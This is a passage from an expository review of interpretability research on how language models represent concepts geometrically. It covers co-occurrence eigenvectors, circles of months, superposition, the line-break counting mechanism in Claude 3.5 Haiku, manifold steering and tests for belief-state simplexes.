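King − man + woman is (0.74, −0.74), exactly the vector for queen. If we use the ratios instead of their logarithms, the matrix has additional eigenvectors for combinations of attributes, which can spoil the analogy as the number of dimensions grows. On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that logarithms gave better results on a standard set of 19,544 analogies.

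Analogies also still work when the matrix entries that directly link their word pairs are removed. With ten attributes, there are 1,024 possible words and the matrix has about a million entries, of which only 1,024 link words that differ in gender alone. Setting those to zero hardly affects the direction for gender, which depends on all the other entries. When the researchers deleted the corresponding pairs from the Wikipedia matrix, accuracy on analogies fell only slightly.

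Some attributes make sense only within a category, as "has feathers" does for animals but not for governments. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the account to hierarchies of categories. They assume that words co-occur less the further apart they are on the tree, and prove that the leading eigenvectors then separate broad categories before narrower ones. In a small tree of organisms, the second component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They find the same order in word2vec embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens.

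### Networks that memorise a graph

Experiments on artificial graphs show that deeper networks can also build a global arrangement from pairs alone. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. In each graph, many separate paths led out from a central node. The training data contained every link between neighbouring nodes, in both directions. For three quarters of the paths, the data also included a harder task, in which the model was given the node at the far end and had to name the first node after the centre.

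On the remaining paths, the transformers answered this question with up to 100 percent accuracy. They had given nodes on the same path similar vectors, so they only needed to find the neighbour of the centre most similar to the end node. A network that stored the links in a lookup table would have to trace the path back one link at a time, and learning to chain up to ten lookups without intermediate feedback should be extremely hard. Nodes on the same path also had similar vectors in networks trained only on the links. Mamba, an architecture without attention, gave similar results.

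Linked nodes are like words that co-occur, so the same mathematics applies. In a ring of twelve nodes, C(d) is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The matrix is circulant, with eigenvalues 2 cos(2π*k*/12). Apart from the constant eigenvector, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the sine and cosine waves that complete one cycle around the ring. These two components place the nodes on a circle, even though nodes on opposite sides never appear together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that simple two-layer networks learn arrangements of this kind, and that transformers learn less tidy versions of them.

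It is still unclear why the networks keep mainly the leading eigenvectors. Word2vec has to drop the others because it has too few dimensions. These networks did not face that limit, since the same architectures could learn a lookup table when the researchers froze the node vectors. In small graphs, a lookup table formed after two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The table was also at most about twice as complex as the geometry. A two-layer network with more dimensions than nodes still settled on a few leading eigenvectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues partially explain the result for the two-layer network and leave deeper networks as an open problem.

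### From word embeddings to deep models

The theorems about months, years and analogies cover models with one fixed vector per word, trained on pairs of words. Language models often show the predicted shapes too, but nobody has derived this result for a transformer.

Several results help explain the agreement. The simplicity experiments of Rende and colleagues indicated that transformers learn interactions among a few tokens before more complicated ones, so pair statistics may shape their representations early in training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified version of next-token training in which concepts emerge as principal components of the data's statistics. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues found clusters of related words and cyclical structures in small networks that compress lists of the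 words in a passage. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in real language models, attention averaged over a large body of text correlates strongly with co-occurrence. Attention could therefore help carry the geometry of word pairs through the layers.

Co-occurrence may not be the only source of such geometry. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes a temporary semantic geometry in networks trained on artificial data without the usual co-occurrence signal. A periodic pattern also does not show that a model has learned anything useful about a concept. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic patterns in the number embeddings of transformers, other language models and classical word embeddings. The patterns persisted when researchers removed the co-occurrence of numbers with other text, prevented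 numbers from interacting or shortened the context. But each of these changes made it harder for probes to read the numbers' remainders after division, which a model could use for arithmetic.

### Concept geometry and belief geometry

Concept geometry describes where "January" lies in relation to "February", while belief geometry places each text according to what it implies about a hidden state. Co-occurrence counts ignore word order, since P(i, j) equals P(j, i), but in the Mess3 process the texts AB and BA lead to different belief states. A belief state also changes with every informative token, while a word2vec vector stays fixed after training.

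The two geometries represent uncertainty differently. Suppose one text makes January and July equally likely as the month of an event, and another makes April and October equally likely. These beliefs are different points in a simplex with twelve corners, one for each month. But on a flat circle of months, both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a model that represented each belief as an average of points on the circle could not distinguish them.

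The smaller circles can separate January and July from April and October, because the twice-a-year circle puts the first pair at one point and the second pair at the opposite point. With an exponential fall-off, all the waves together give the twelve months eleven dimensions, as many as the simplex has. The circle of months could therefore be the most visible part of a very uneven simplex, with the months at its corners and texts that leave the month uncertain in between. The two theories would then complement each other, because word statistics predict the distances and angles that the theory of belief states leaves open. This is a conjecture. Testing it requires activations from texts that leave the month uncertain, but the experiments on circles used prompts that name the month.

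## Directions, curved surfaces and whether the model computes with them

To explain how a language model works, researchers need a unit of description that works like a variable in a computer program. Most have used directions in activation space, such as one direction for French text and another for gender. Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors both use directions this way. The circles and curves described in earlier sections suggest that some concepts need a unit larger than a single direction.

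### Three senses of a linear representation

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. These papers do not all mean the same thing by it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses:

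- Subspace: the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the activations.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector to the activations changes this concept and no other.

Park and colleagues prove that the three are connected at the last layer. There, the score of each token is the dot product of the final activation *h* and that token's output vector *u*. The total in the softmax cancels when we compare two tokens, which leaves

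log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *h* · (*u*(queen) − *u*(king))

If all such pairs differ in the same direction, that direction gives a linear readout of gender. Adding a vector *v* to *h* changes the logarithm by *v* · (*u*(queen) − *u*(king)), which connects the first sense to the third.

The best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose that the step from "king" to "queen" is (2, 0) and the step from "king" to "roi", the French word, is (1, 1). Adding (2, 0) to the activation makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it does the same for "roi". Adding (1, −1) also makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it does not change the balance between "roi" and "king", because 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Park and colleagues remove this mismatch by redefining angles so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They can do this because training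 does not fix the ordinary angles. One can transform all the output vectors by an invertible matrix and compensate in the activations without changing any prediction.

They found directions for gender, translation and other concepts in Llama 2 7B. The right angles between these directions only weakly support the theory because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even random vectors are almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The proofs also cover only the last layer, while probes and steering vectors tend to work best in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch.

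Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because it allows exceptions. They propose that every claim name the model, layer, feature and data. The result can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99 percent.

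### Superposition

If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a residual stream with *d* dimensions could hold only *d* concepts. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* made the idea prominent. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* describes the observation behind it, that feature vectors generally neither align with single neurons nor form exact right angles with one another.

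A plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these unit vectors is −1/2. When only the first feature is active, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. When two features are active, each reads 1/2 instead of 1, so they are still identifiable but their strength is wrong. When all three are active, their vectors sum to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once. It works better in larger spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016, so the space can hold many more than 4,096 features with little interference.

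### Features with more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues give a definition under which the circle of weekdays is a single feature rather than two ordinary ones, even though any point on a circle is a sum of two directions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, an example of parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. If one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

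Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions in GPT-2 from least to most reducible. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples, so it is unclear how common such features are.

In their proposal, an activation is still a sum of many features, few of them active at once, but each feature has its own small subspace instead of a single direction, and these subspaces are nearly at right angles to one another. The circle therefore refutes the strong hypothesis but is compatible with superposition. Lee and colleagues list a more radical counterexample, in which a type of recurrent network represents a token's position in concentric layers.

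Modell and colleagues try to explain what distances within such a subspace mean. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates and the number of days separating them. Each value corresponds to one unit vector, and nearby values correspond to nearby vectors. They then assume that for small distances *d*, cosine similarity is a smooth function *g*(*d*²) that falls as *d* grows. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for nearby values

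(distance in activation space)² = 2 − 2*g*(*d*²) ≈ −2*g*′(0)*d*²

Every small step along the curve is thus √(−2*g*′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. These steps add up, so lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends.

Calendar years failed this test in GPT-2 because recent years were too far apart in the model's representations. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of the model's release, the correlation between the two kinds of distance rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The logarithm is plausible, since people write more about recent years, but the researchers adopted it after the simpler scale had failed. Because the theory lets them choose the distance, they need to test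 their choice on a second data set.

### A curve that is easy to read and hard to steer along

The statistics of word pairs explain why such curves bend, but Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is also useful. The next layer begins with linear operations, which can compute more functions from a bent curve than from a straight line, where their outputs can only rise or fall steadily. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) searched Llama 2 7B for every function of release date that a linear map could recover from the names of songs, books and films. Some of these functions approximately singled out individual decades, which would be impossible if the years lay on a straight line.

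A small example shows how a bent curve can pass one test of linearity and fail the others. Suppose a model represents a quantity *z* between −1 and 1 by the point (*z*, *z*²):

| *z* | Activation |
|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) |
| 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) |

A linear probe can read *z* perfectly from the first number, and a later layer can use the second to detect whether *z* is close to zero. If a researcher steers the activation in a straight line from *z* = −1 to *z* = 1, the halfway point is (0, 1). The probe reads *z* as 0 there, but the second number is still 1, its value at both endpoints. No ordinary input produces this combination, and later layers may respond to it in odd ways.

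No single steering vector would work here either, because moving from 0 to 1/2 requires adding (1/2, 1/4), while moving from 1/2 to 1 requires adding (1/2, 3/4). The representation is linear in the measurement sense but not in the subspace or intervention senses. Some of the disagreement about whether representations are linear is therefore about what "linear" means. One person may report an accurate probe and another a curve, and both may be right about the same activations.

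### Counting the characters in a line

The clearest case of a model computing with a curve is predicting line breaks in text with lines of fixed width. The model must determine when the next word will no longer fit, but the tokens it receives don't include their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

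The model first counts the characters since the last line break. After the model's second layer, a linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. The average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve rather than a single straight line, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variation. The curve ripples for the same mathematical reason as the curve of years. Gurnee and colleagues see it as a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and 150 separate directions, which would take up too much space.

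Several attention heads build the curve together. Each attends to the previous line break and roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since then, at about four characters per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight ray, and only the sum is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

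The second step is to compare the count with the width of the line. The model stores the widths of earlier lines at the line-break tokens, on another curve. An attention head decides where to look by applying one matrix to the current activation and another to each earlier one, then taking dot products. In certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other. If both curves were simple circles with an angle *a* per character, the score for a count *i* and a width *k* would be proportional to

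cos(*a*(*k* − *i* − *s*))

where *s* is the offset that the rotation produces. The score peaks when exactly *s* characters remain, whatever the width of the line. With one-dimensional representations, the dot product would be proportional to *i* × *k*, which simply grows along the line and has no peak near its end.

A single boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, since one head's output was similar with 5 and with 17 remaining. The model has several boundary heads with different offsets, and their combined output traces a two-dimensional curve on which these cases are distinct.

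In the last step, the model compares the space left with the length of the word it is about to predict. Late in the network, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the main example, the line already held 42 of its 50 characters and the continuation " aluminum." needed ten, so the model predicted a line break.

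Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by deleting the six-dimensional subspace, which harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line. As with the months, these tests show only that the model uses the information. The boundary heads provide evidence that the shape matters, because their rotation would not produce a fixed offset if the counts were arranged arbitrarily. Another head in the same layer did not align the two curves.

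Another test changed only the text. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting these two characters into the prose example, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

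The study covers one model and does not settle how that model combines the widths of several earlier lines. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in openly available models, using lines of 150 characters. Smooth, ordered curves appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7 percent of the line breaks, against 63.8 percent for the much smaller Pythia-410m, so training data probably matters more than size. Probe fit was only loosely related to performance. Gemma 3 models predicted 64 to 75 percent of the breaks, but the best probe on the 4-billion-parameter version reached an R² of only 0.49. T-Tech did not test whether any of these models rotate their curves as Claude does.

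Directions and curves can be two descriptions of the same thing. A sparse autoencoder divided the character count into ten overlapping features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, and together they reproduced the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues first tried one-dimensional probes, which failed, and they found the curve only because they learned from these features what to look for. But the rotation is a complicated set of interactions when described with the separate features, whereas it is a single operation on the curve. I think the best argument for treating curves as units is that they make the computation shorter to describe, even where directions describe it correctly.

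### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested curves by moving activations along them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages and a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the same questions. When the answer is Friday, for instance, most of the probability not assigned to Friday goes to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for the seven days also form a loop.

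The researchers then steered from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs deviated from the output curve. They defined the distance between two distributions *p* and *q* as −log Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. In a reverse test, they searched for activations that would produce a path along the output curve. They then measured how well the activation curve matched those activations, with a straight line as the baseline.

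| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same, in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Straying of outputs, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| The same, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test, match with the curve (R²) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
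| The same, match with a straight line (R²) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve moved the answer through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. The same contrast appeared when the model had to learn a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words from its prompt, where moving along one axis of the fitted surface left the position on the other axis nearly unchanged. It also appeared in a small network trained to predict images of a car in a valley. Straight paths produced blurred cars, and Goodfire reports that some ran into a different part of the curve, making the car jump to the corresponding place.

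The comparison favours the curve partly by construction. The curved path from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model would be expected to produce those answers on the way. A path of straight segments between neighbouring days would be a useful control, because it would show whether the smooth curve adds anything beyond the order of the points. The reverse test has less of this problem because its search was guided only by the outputs, though it was limited to the leading dimensions of the subspace used for the curve.

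The jumps are also less clearly a fault than they appear. In a belief simplex, the straight path from certainty about Monday to certainty about Friday passes through an even split between the two, which would be a sensible output for a text that said the day was one or the other. Wurgaft and colleagues' definition counts any such split as unnatural because it is based on questions with a single correct answer. The stronger evidence against straight paths is that, near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

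Layer 28 is also close to the end of this 32-layer model. Feucht and colleagues located the addition in calendar questions at layer 18 of the same model, so steering at layer 28 changes an answer that the model has already computed. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled outputs directly and did not manipulate intermediate steps. Their results are good evidence that the curve controls the answer, but the line-counting study is better evidence of how a model computes with a curve.

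### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can show that a model uses a quantity, while a probe shows only that the quantity is present. But the intervention may create an activation that the model never produces. If the output depends on a direction along which activations do not vary in ordinary text, pushing the activation in that direction would change the output, even though the direction carries no information in normal use. An intervention can also miss a quantity that the model does use, if a straight push fails to control it because the push also disturbs something else, as in the example of (*z*, *z*²).

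Engels and colleagues deliberately made such activations by moving the weekday representation in Mistral 7B to points throughout the plane, from the centre of the circle to twice its radius. They recorded the model's top answer at each point. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which they took as evidence that the model encodes the day as an angle. But ordinary prompts put the activation near one of seven points on the circle, and a rule that picked the nearest of these would also make the answer depend mainly on the angle.

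Staying on a fitted curve reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Gupta and colleagues found empty stretches between the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, so a path along a smooth ring may also pass through activations that ordinary text rarely or never produces. Modell steered along the fitted curve of release dates in Llama 2 7B and could shift the year the model gave for a song, book or film. Release dates are a more natural setting for such a test because they fill their curve more densely than the seven weekdays do.

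Changing the text, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "@@", avoids artificial activations but gives less control over which part of the model changes. Their case is persuasive because the altered text, the substituted activations and the weights of the boundary heads all support the same mechanism.

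## Evidence for belief states in language models

The best evidence for belief states comes from small transformers trained on sequences from known generators. Nobody has such a generator for ordinary text, so researchers have tried other methods, including giving pretrained models prompts from a simple statistical source, searching activations for simplexes, planting a hidden variable in generated text, and asking a model for its estimates as it processes text.

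### Estimating a distribution from numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Meta's Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its output after each comma is a probability distribution over the next number, which can be compared with the true distribution. The two were close after about 100 numbers, although nobody had trained the model for this task.

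The researchers then varied the mean and the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 traced a smooth, strongly bent curve. Varying the standard deviation around a fixed mean traced a second curve at right angles to the first. Linear probes could tell nine means apart with 87 to 99 percent accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate the further along the curve the pairs were, so no single direction represents a higher mean.

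In another test, the source's mean switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, while its spread stayed the same. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

An ideal reader who assumes that the source never changes would adapt much more slowly. After 300 numbers from the new source, this reader would average over all 1,300 and predict a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196. The model clearly does not track that reader's beliefs. A reader who expects occasional changes would soon discard the old numbers and be unsure of the new spread for a while, which is roughly what the model did. The model also responded faster as the source kept switching back and forth. However, Sarfati and colleagues calculated beliefs only for the reader who expects no change, so the model's agreement with the other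 reader is qualitative.

The curves also may not show beliefs. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal reader can estimate the mean to within about 10. The model should therefore be fairly sure of the means along the curve, which makes the curve closer to concept geometry. Uncertainty is more likely to appear in the activations just after a switch.

In the steering test, the researchers tried to move the mean of the predictions from 300 to 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700 raised the mean but made the spread far too large. Moving the activation along a curve fitted through the averages for intermediate means kept the spread much closer to 100. As with the weekdays in the previous section, the curve had an advantage because it passed near the average activation for the target. The researchers made these changes in the last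 layer, so the test shows how the output depends on the activation but provides little evidence about how the model arrives at its estimate.

Accurate predictions do not by themselves show that a model tracks a belief state. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 pretrained models sequences from 75 HMMs with four hidden states each. As the context grew, the models' predictions generally approached those of a reader who knows the HMM. The researchers compared these predictions with those of rules that use only the last few tokens and of a method that repeatedly updates something like a belief state, but no single method matched the models in every setting. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single HMM, and it behaved almost exactly like the best linear rule for the last eight tokens. Such a rule works well when old tokens quickly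 become irrelevant, so a convincing test needs cases where the rule's predictions differ from those based on the belief state.

### Searching for simplexes in Gemma

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Google's Gemma-2-9B without choosing a hidden variable first. Levinson grouped the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder for layer 20, which has 16,384 of them, putting together entries whose directions share a low-dimensional subspace. Levinson then used a small neural network to look for a simplex that could account for each group's activity on web text.

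Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that sum to one. These weights, called barycentric coordinates, are the probabilities of the hidden states in a belief simplex. The method recovered all five parts of an artificial process with known beliefs, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma it produced 13 candidates, 11 of which were triangles.

A triangle is easy to find even where there are no beliefs. Suppose one dictionary entry responds to text in the first person, another to the second person and another to the third. The fitting method will treat the three entries as corners and place every text somewhere between them. But if only one entry matters at a time, the entries merely divide up the possible contexts. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact.

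If the coordinates encode a real mixture, they should together predict the next token better than any single coordinate does. Levinson compared how well the full set and single coordinates predicted the log-probabilities of 50 tokens, first for texts near the corners and then for texts in the interior. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one of these tests, and two passed both.

For comparison, Levinson assembled random groups of entries and kept the three "null clusters" that passed the same geometric screening. None of them passed either test. According to a table caption in the paper, one null cluster passed on interior texts, but the p-value in the table is 1.00 for all three, meaning no sign of an advantage. The main text matches the table.

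Three null clusters are too few to make this contrast convincing. If real and null clusters were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still be among the real clusters about 29 percent of the time. The comparison is also uneven. A point in a triangle has two free coordinates, but a single entry supplies only one number, so any two entries that each carry some information could beat the best single entry. A regression on two or three entries would be a fairer comparison.

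Steering did not separate the candidate clusters from the null clusters either. Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner, and another language model judged whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. Eight candidates had corners recognisable enough for this test, and they scored between 0.12 and 0.42 out of 1. The null clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and only one candidate scored above that range.

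This cluster of six entries is also the only one with both a predictive advantage and a steering result. Its corners seem to stand for the first, second and third person. However, the judging model almost never identified the second-person corner, even in unsteered text, and the successful steering ran between the other two corners. On interior texts, the coordinates predicted worse than the best single entry. Only the line between first and third person is therefore well supported. Levinson had excluded two-cornered shapes from the search because they are no different from an ordinary linear feature.

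### A hidden variable planted in text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder. Jerpelea arranged the directions in a ring, and at each token the active direction either stayed the same, with probability 0.95, or changed to one of its two neighbours, with probability 0.025 each. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone.

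Jerpelea could compute how likely Gemma was to write each token under each of the eight directions, so the usual update rule gives the exact belief about which direction was active at every point in the text. A linear probe predicted this belief from the new model with an R² of 0.49. The direction that the probe ranked highest was the true one 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the exact belief and 12.5 percent for guessing.

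A control model was trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, so there was no ring to learn. A probe on this model still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52 percent on the ring documents. Most of the original result therefore comes from recognising which direction is shaping the recent text. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 of R² to knowledge of which states follow which. The two models did equally well before the first change of state in each document, where such knowledge should help very little, and this supports Jerpelea's explanation.

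The experiment also tests whether a process that shapes beliefs can shape concept geometry. Jerpelea averaged the activations for all the tokens written in each of the eight states. In a PCA plot, the averages lay around a ring in the right order.

This visible ring was an artefact. Just after a move from state 2 to state 3, the activations still contain traces of state 2. The average for state 3 is therefore pulled towards states 2 and 4, the only states that can come before it. Suppose each average consists of the state's own vector plus half the average of its neighbours' vectors. By the same arithmetic as for the circle of months, this mixing multiplies the wave that goes *k* times round the ring by

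1 + ½ cos(2π*k*/8)

Even if the eight vectors started out random, the wave that goes round once would on average end up with 1.8 times the variance of the wave that goes round twice, and more than four times that of the wave that goes round three times. PCA would then tend to show a ring even though the model had never arranged the states in one.

Jerpelea used only the opening of each document, to remove the traces of earlier states. The ring no longer appeared in the first two principal components. Jerpelea then searched for a plane on which the averages trace a circle in the order of the ring, and found one that accounts for 38 percent of their variance. The true order fitted best among the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states around a ring, but it ranked near the middle in the control models.

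The ranking is good evidence that the order of the states affected the model. The effect is small, though, because even a random order would account for about 29 percent of the variance on average. Eight points can span seven dimensions, and a circle uses two of them.

It is less clear whether the model arranges the states themselves in a ring, separately from its beliefs about them. A reader who is sure of state 3 must still allow for an unseen move to state 2 or 4, so the average belief during state 3 leans towards these neighbours, even in the opening stretch. If activations encode beliefs linearly, their averages will form a ring for this reason alone. Restricting the analysis to tokens where the exact belief is almost certain would help to separate the two explanations. The co-occurrence theory also predicts a ring, because words that neighbouring states favour tend to appear near each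 other. Jerpelea tried only one ring and one set of directions, and did not intervene on the trained model.

### Emotions in stories

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, studied how estimates change in more natural text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories written by a language model. After each sentence, they asked Llama to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was so far. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole and recovers when he rescues the creatures trapped there.

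The researchers also gave the model only the story and recorded the activation at the end of each sentence. Linear probes predicted the ratings from these activations with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model evidently has this information before anyone asks about emotions. The error was 0.11 for a set of arbitrary, unrelated concepts, which shows that probes can work even when the concepts are not systematically related.

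To test for a shared geometry, Bigelow and colleagues reduced both the ratings and the activations to a few dimensions and measured how far apart the emotions were in each. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.92. The distances between ratings also correlated at 0.93 with distances from a 1977 study in which people judged how pleasant and how energetic various emotions are. However, six emotions make only 15 pairs, and comparing ratings with activations gave a correlation of 0.71 even for the arbitrary concepts.

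Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings for others: steering towards sadness raised anger and lowered happiness. The distance between two emotions partly predicted this side effect, with a correlation of 0.65. Steering along a probe's direction in a single layer had no effect, because later layers cancelled the change, but steering across seven layers worked. These results are good evidence that the model uses the representations when it gives its ratings.

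It is doubtful that the ratings are beliefs in the technical sense. A score of 5 for sadness could mean that the story is moderately sad, or that it is equally likely to be very sad or not sad at all. The researchers averaged the scores from 0 to 10, weighted by the model's probabilities, which gives 5 in both cases. There is also no correct posterior to compare the ratings with. The probes show that the activations match the model's own later answers, but the fit could be just as good if those answers violated Bayes' rule.

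### Words on a grid

A prompt can also give familiar words a new arrangement in a model's activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4 × 4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk on the grid, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. As the walk went on, the average activations for the words came to form a grid. When the researchers placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the circle of days in calendar order stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

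The current word reveals the position on the grid, so this is concept geometry rather than belief geometry. The grid itself is hidden, but the model could infer it from the walk. Park and colleagues found that words linked on the grid came closest together in activation space shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word. They took this as a sign that the model first works out the grid's structure and then uses it.

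A simpler explanation is that the model uses the induction heads described earlier to look up what followed the current word earlier in the walk. Arditi (2026) tested this in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* by switching off attention heads. The intact model put about 90 percent of its probability on valid next words. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, this fell to about 40 percent, but the grid remained. Without the 32 heads that attend most to the previous token, it fell to about 30 percent and the grid broke up. Removing 32 other heads at random left the probability on valid words at about 85 percent.

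Arditi then took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours on the grid. This single step made a grid appear in a PCA plot. The same effect produced Jerpelea's first ring, since the previous word in the walk is always a neighbour of the current one. It does not explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the walk, even though heads that copy from the previous token are active from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a theory in which the arrangement builds up gradually, through a bias towards patterns that vary slowly across the graph.

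Copying may not be the full explanation. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two arrangements in separate subspaces. They argue that copying alone would produce one blended arrangement. They also replaced a late activation at the end of one walk with an activation from a walk on the other graph. This raised the scores of valid next words on the other graph, including words whose link to the current word had never occurred in the altered prompt. But those links could have occurred in the prompt that supplied the activation, so the activation may have carried over words that the model had looked up there.

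A model that has formed the grid often can't use it for another task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. In one task, the models saw a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. They were right about 40 percent of the time on the 4 × 4 grid. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the only difficulty. The grid was also less distinct in the activations for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk, which suggests that the models don't carry it over to the new task.

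### What is missing for ordinary text

None of these studies compares a pretrained model's activations with independently calculated beliefs about a hidden variable in naturally written text. The labels for Levinson's corners come from a language model that read examples near each corner, and the emotion ratings come from the model under study. The beliefs in Jerpelea's study are exact, but they concern a variable that does not occur in natural language.

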